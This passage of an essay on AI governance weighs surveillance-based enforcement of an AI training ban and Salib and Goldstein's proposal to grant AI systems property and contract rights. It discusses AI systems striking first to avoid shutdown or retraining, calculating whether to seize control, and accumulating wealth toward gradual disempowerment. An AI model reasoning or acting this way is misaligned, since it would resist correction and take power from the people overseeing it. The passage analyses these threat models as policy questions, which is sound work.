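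Such a world could survive only if someone could stop almost every attempt in advance. To show what this might take, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officials step in when they see something suspicious. He also argues that some technologies would require much stronger global governance, because governments themselves would be the danger. He warns that both remedies could lead to despotism, which Caplan also fears from world government.

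This trade is real when anyone could build a dangerous technology at home, but AI is not like that yet. Training the most capable systems takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that only a few factories can make, so inspectors could enforce a ban by monitoring chips and buildings instead of people. Governments already inspect uranium enrichment plants without putting the public under surveillance.

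A ban on training dangerous AI may become harder to enforce over time. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and that better methods and better chips cut the number needed by two-thirds each year. After five years it would take about 400 chips, few enough to fit in an office, and after ten years about two. Inspectors would then have to search homes, or governments would have to ban research into better chips and methods too. Those who favour a ban can reply that this is a reason to start early, while enforcement is easy, and to use the time to learn how to build AI safely. But if that work took twenty years, the ban might have to become very intrusive before it could end.

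The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States. According to a critical November article in Reason, it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The writer objects that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal. A law that covers more systems also requires the government to watch more people.

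Still, a national department that licenses AI companies is far from being a world government. The more immediate danger is that the law would bind only Americans. Unless China and others accepted the same limits, the ban would be the long slowdown by one country in the table above, which did badly on both risks. If other countries did accept them, they would need a way to check on each other, which would again raise the question of who oversees the inspectors.

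Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that a working ban would also deny a tyrant the AI soldiers and surveillance that could keep him in power forever. Suppose the chance of a permanent AI-powered tyranny is 6% without a ban. If a ban cut this to 1% but added a 3% chance that its enforcers became tyrants, the total risk of tyranny would fall to about 4%, and the risk of extinction would fall too.

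How safe a ban is depends largely on whether its enforcers can keep the AI they forbid to everyone else. Surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes would need AI to watch the recordings, and an agency that alone had very capable AI could be hard to remove. A ban would be safer if it applied to the enforcers too, used inspectors from rival countries, and expired unless legislatures renewed it. But it might be weaker, since any large country could let it lapse.

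### Paying AI systems not to fight

The last decision is whether to offer AI systems something so that they have less reason to take control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue that, without such an offer, people and AI systems with different goals would be pushed toward conflict, even though both would do better at peace, because neither could trust the other to keep it. The AI system knows that people may shut it down or retrain it as soon as they discover its goals, so it has a reason to strike first. People know this, so they have a reason to shut it down before it does.

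To prevent conflict between people and AI systems, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI system that earned money by working for people would lose future income if it attacked them, and people would lose a useful trading partner if they destroyed it. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict because it would give neither side much to gain from keeping the peace.

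Whether an AI system would take such an offer depends on its aims and its chance of winning. Suppose it has a 20% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will accept only a peaceful share larger than 20%. If it has a modest aim, such as keeping a few data centres running, it may accept 1%. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, a system that values resources proportionally will accept only more than 90%, which would leave people with less than 10%. Concessions therefore work best with AI systems that have modest aims or are still fairly weak.

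The main objection to giving AI systems rights meant to prevent a violent takeover is that they could use what they gain by trading to take control peacefully. If they started with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own more than half of all wealth in about 30 years. Companies also have legal rights and can grow very large, but they belong to human shareholders, whereas a wealthy AI system would belong to nobody. It could buy computing power, hire people and pay for political campaigns. The rights might then lead to gradual disempowerment, or help an AI system prepare a violent takeover, in which case they would make both risks worse.

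Taxes and limits on what AI systems may own would slow this. Salib and Goldstein could add that refusing all concessions doesn't keep people in charge either, because gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI systems own nothing.

Limits also make the offer harder to believe. AI systems have little reason to trust promises from people who often test them with made-up situations, and an AI system that expects voters to take its property away at the next election still has a reason to strike first. To prevent conflict, the promise has to be hard to break, which also makes it hard to correct if the AI systems behave worse than people had hoped. Small, immediate payments for specific work avoid most of this problem because neither side has to rely on the other for long. A permanent right to a share of the world's resources or to a vote would give AI systems a much stronger reason to keep the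 peace, but it would also be much closer to submission.
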